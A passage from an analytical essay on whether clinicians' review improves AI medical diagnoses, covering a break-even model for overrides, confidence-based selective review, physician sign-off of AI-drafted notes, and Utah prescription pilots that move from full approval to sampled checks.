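The framework assumes only two possible answers, which makes errors easier to correct than they are in most diagnosis. If a clinician knows that "fracture" is wrong, then "no fracture" must be right. But when there are more possible answers, ruling one out isn't enough. A doctor who realises that the man with the broken pelvis doesn't have cancer still has to think of immobilisation.

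The PULSE experiment had no such shortcut, and review did worse there. PULSE got 47 of 82 diagnoses right. None of the five specialists who revised their own diagnoses after seeing its output matched that score, though the best of the physicians who had the output from the start got 51.

Retrieved evidence helps a clinician who reviews every answer only if it raises *d* without raising *f* too much. Evidence on the second diagnosis could do that. A bad citation may mainly raise *f*, because a strong model's statement is usually true even when the passage cited for it is irrelevant. A clinician who overrode the model whenever a cited passage didn't support its statement would soon fail the break-even test.

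### Which replies have evidence?

Perhaps the best-supported reason to think a clinician's review still helps is that people and models make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 vignettes. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because their errors tended to cancel out. Even adding one person to a group of models improved its accuracy. But these diagnoses were pooled, and no one could veto anyone else's. The result therefore supports asking a clinician for an independent opinion more than it supports giving her the final say over the model's diagnosis.

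Clinicians also know things that the model doesn't. They can see that the patient looks ill, or know that he never takes his tablets. Most experiments can't test whether this knowledge helps, because they give the clinician and the model the same text. The clinics in Nairobi provide some field evidence, as GPT-4o recommended drugs there that clinicians knew were unavailable. This argument for review is weaker when clinicians can type what they know into the model, because having useful information to add doesn't mean they should also overrule the model's answer.

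A related objection is that vignettes leave out a good part of a doctor's work, because somebody has already taken the history, ordered the right tests and removed irrelevant details. This is a fair criticism of most of the essay's evidence, and the essay acknowledges that few of the studies took place in real care. Newer studies have begun to answer it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that chose which examinations and tests to look up in the records of real emergency patients. When results were weighted to the same mix of diseases, the agent diagnosed 84.6% of cases correctly, compared with 77.6% for four physicians on a sample of those cases. The agent still depended partly on clinicians, because it read the radiologists' reports and not the scans.

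Better diagnoses may not lead to better health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which decision support from a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Because the trial tested clinicians using a model, it is a reason for caution about claims that patients do better with either clinician review or the model alone. No comparable trial has shown that patients do better with AI alone.

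The break-even condition counts every error equally, and errors differ a great deal in severity. Missing giant cell arteritis, for example, is far worse than treating it unnecessarily for a few days. If the errors a reviewer repairs are on average *k* times as harmful as the ones she introduces, the condition becomes

$$k\,(1-p)\,d > p f$$

With *p* = 0.90, *f* = 0.05 and *k* = 3, the clinician needs to correct only 15% of the errors instead of 45%. The logic is sound, but the evidence that reviewers achieve a high *k* is weak. The junior clinicians who looked for GPT-4o's hallucinations were no better at finding them when the stakes were higher.

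Finally, patients may want a person who answers for the decision. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He offered no data, though Emanuel concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Higher accuracy wouldn't refute this claim, because it is about what patients value. But a doctor can answer for a decision without reviewing it. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, and a company physician will stay listed as the prescriber even once the AI decides by itself, according to Drug Topics (2026). The patient's label would then name a physician even though no doctor had looked at the case.

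### Sending only the doubtful cases to a clinician

If review helps when the model is often wrong and hurts when it is nearly always right, it makes sense to review only the cases where the model is often wrong. In selective review, the system keeps the cases in which it is confident and sends the rest to a clinician. Its performance is measured by coverage, the share of cases the system keeps, and by accuracy on those cases.

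Bao and colleagues measured both for their agent, Decision2Care, on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. At each step, the agent gives a probability for every option on a list, such as possible tests or diagnoses, without writing out its reasoning. A simple program acts on the probabilities. At the end, the agent reports its confidence in the diagnosis. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, it would have kept 49.3% of the cases and referred the rest to a clinician. It was right in 98.5% of the cases it kept, and 67 of its 71 errors were in the cases it would have referred.

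The break-even condition shows how much this could help a reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of right answers:

| Cases | Agent right | Agent wrong | Errors she must repair to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 546 | 475 | 71 | 33% |
| 269 kept by the agent | 265 | 4 | Can't break even |
| 277 sent to her | 210 | 67 | 16% |

Suppose the clinician corrects 40% of the errors she sees. If she reviews every case, she corrects about 28 errors and introduces about 24, a net gain of four or five diagnoses. If she reviews only the cases sent to her, she corrects about 27 and introduces about 10 or 11, a net gain of 16. This is also half the work, so she could spend twice as long on each case. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because the cases that confuse the agent may confuse her too.

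No clinician reviewed those 277 cases, so the paper shows how well the agent sorts them but not what would happen once clinicians reviewed them. The sorting also depends on the setting. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, the agent appropriately kept only 4.2% of cases, but it was right in only 84.3% of those. All the patients had one of 12 fairly common diseases, and a confident system is most dangerous when the disease is unexpected. A hospital would therefore have to choose and check its own threshold.

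The four confident errors show what selective review gives up, since nobody would have looked at them. Bao and colleagues traced each to a single imaging report. In one, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent took that as the diagnosis. The recorded diagnosis was inflammation of the pancreas caused by gallstones. (One of the four is arguable. The agent diagnosed the bleeding that a scan showed the day after an operation, but the record gave the disease that had led to the operation.)

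Retrieved evidence has a different use on each side of the confidence threshold. For cases sent to the clinician, the agent's probabilities show which diagnoses are close, and the system could retrieve the best evidence on the two most likely, along with the test that would distinguish them. Because she already knows that the agent's confidence is low, she would be much less tempted to read the evidence as confirmation.

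No clinician reads the references for the cases the agent keeps, so a program has to use them. Nobody had ordered pancreatic enzymes during the agent's work-up of the gallstone patient, and a program that checked the work-up against a retrieved guideline could have flagged the missing test. When Bao and colleagues added the patient's result for lipase, one of those enzymes, the agent kept its wrong diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, which is below the threshold, so a clinician would have seen the case.

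### Signing off after the AI has seen the patient

Google's researchers tried a version in which a physician reviews every case after the AI has taken the patient's history. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE to take the history by text chat without giving individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks each message and removes any such advice. The system then drafts a clinical note, with proposed diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads and edits these when she has time, then either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

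The researchers compared this system with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians who worked under the same restrictions, in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. More experienced physicians oversaw all of them. The AI took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans, and the decisions after sign-off were also better. Oversight took less time than a full consultation had in earlier work. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the human groups were at a disadvantage, because clinicians can normally give advice when they take a history.

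That comparison shows that a good draft leads to a good final decision, but not how much the physician's review added to the AI's draft, which is the question the essay raises. To find out, researchers would have to score each draft before and after the physician's edits, counting both the wrong diagnoses she corrected and the right ones she changed to wrong ones.

The arrangement also takes away one of the clinician's main advantages, which is seeing the patient in person. The doctor can't notice that he looks ill, and she knows only what the chat contains unless she calls him. Vedadi and colleagues partly make up for this by showing her the full transcript next to the note. She can check whether the patient really said that the pain came on suddenly, which is as quick as a level 1 check of a citation. Omissions are harder to catch. In one of the study's own examples, the note failed to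 mention that the patient might need hospital care, and she couldn't have found the gap from the transcript. A retrieved guideline on when to admit patients with those symptoms might have helped her find it. But a doctor working through a queue could also find it easier to approve a draft that comes with six supporting papers.

### From approving every case to checking a sample

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that reduces physician review in stages. An AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state has suspended some of its rules for 12 months, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between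 the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) specifies that this is not an endorsement of the technology.

Over time, the physician's job shifts from approving answers to monitoring the system. She can stop a bad prescription at first, but by the end she is estimating how often they happen, and most patients get whatever the AI prescribes. If she finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, even if she catches every error in the cases she reviews.

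A clinician who checks a weekly sample of the AI's prescriptions will probably notice if the system has gone badly wrong, but will probably miss occasional errors. Suppose she checks 20 prescriptions a week and notices half of the errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she has about a 64% chance of noticing at least one error in a given week. The chance falls to about 18% if the AI is wrong 2% of the time.

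Early data from the Doctronic pilot give a rough idea of what is lost when full review ends. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription. In the other cases they asked for more information and a second physician looked, after which at least one physician had approved 97% of the renewals. The second physicians therefore approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had not. If the second physicians were right, the first were holding up about 6% of sound renewals, which is close to the *f* of 5% used above. However, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and Utah's AI office has started its own review. A short delay to a repeat prescription also does fairly little harm, so full review could still be worth it if the remaining 3% included anything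 dangerous.

The case for sampling is stronger for renewing a known drug or choosing an acne cream, which are far simpler tasks than diagnosing a man with high calcium. If a hospital ever did sample diagnoses, it would have to store the retrieved passages with each answer so that a reviewer could check them months later. With no patient waiting, she could spend the 30 minutes that a MEDLINE search takes and look for papers the system had missed. She could also compare cases to find repeated errors. One wrong diagnosis of cancer in a patient with high calcium looks like bad luck, but if she pulled ten such cases and found that the system had hardly ever searched for immobilisation, the developer could fix that fault for every later patient.
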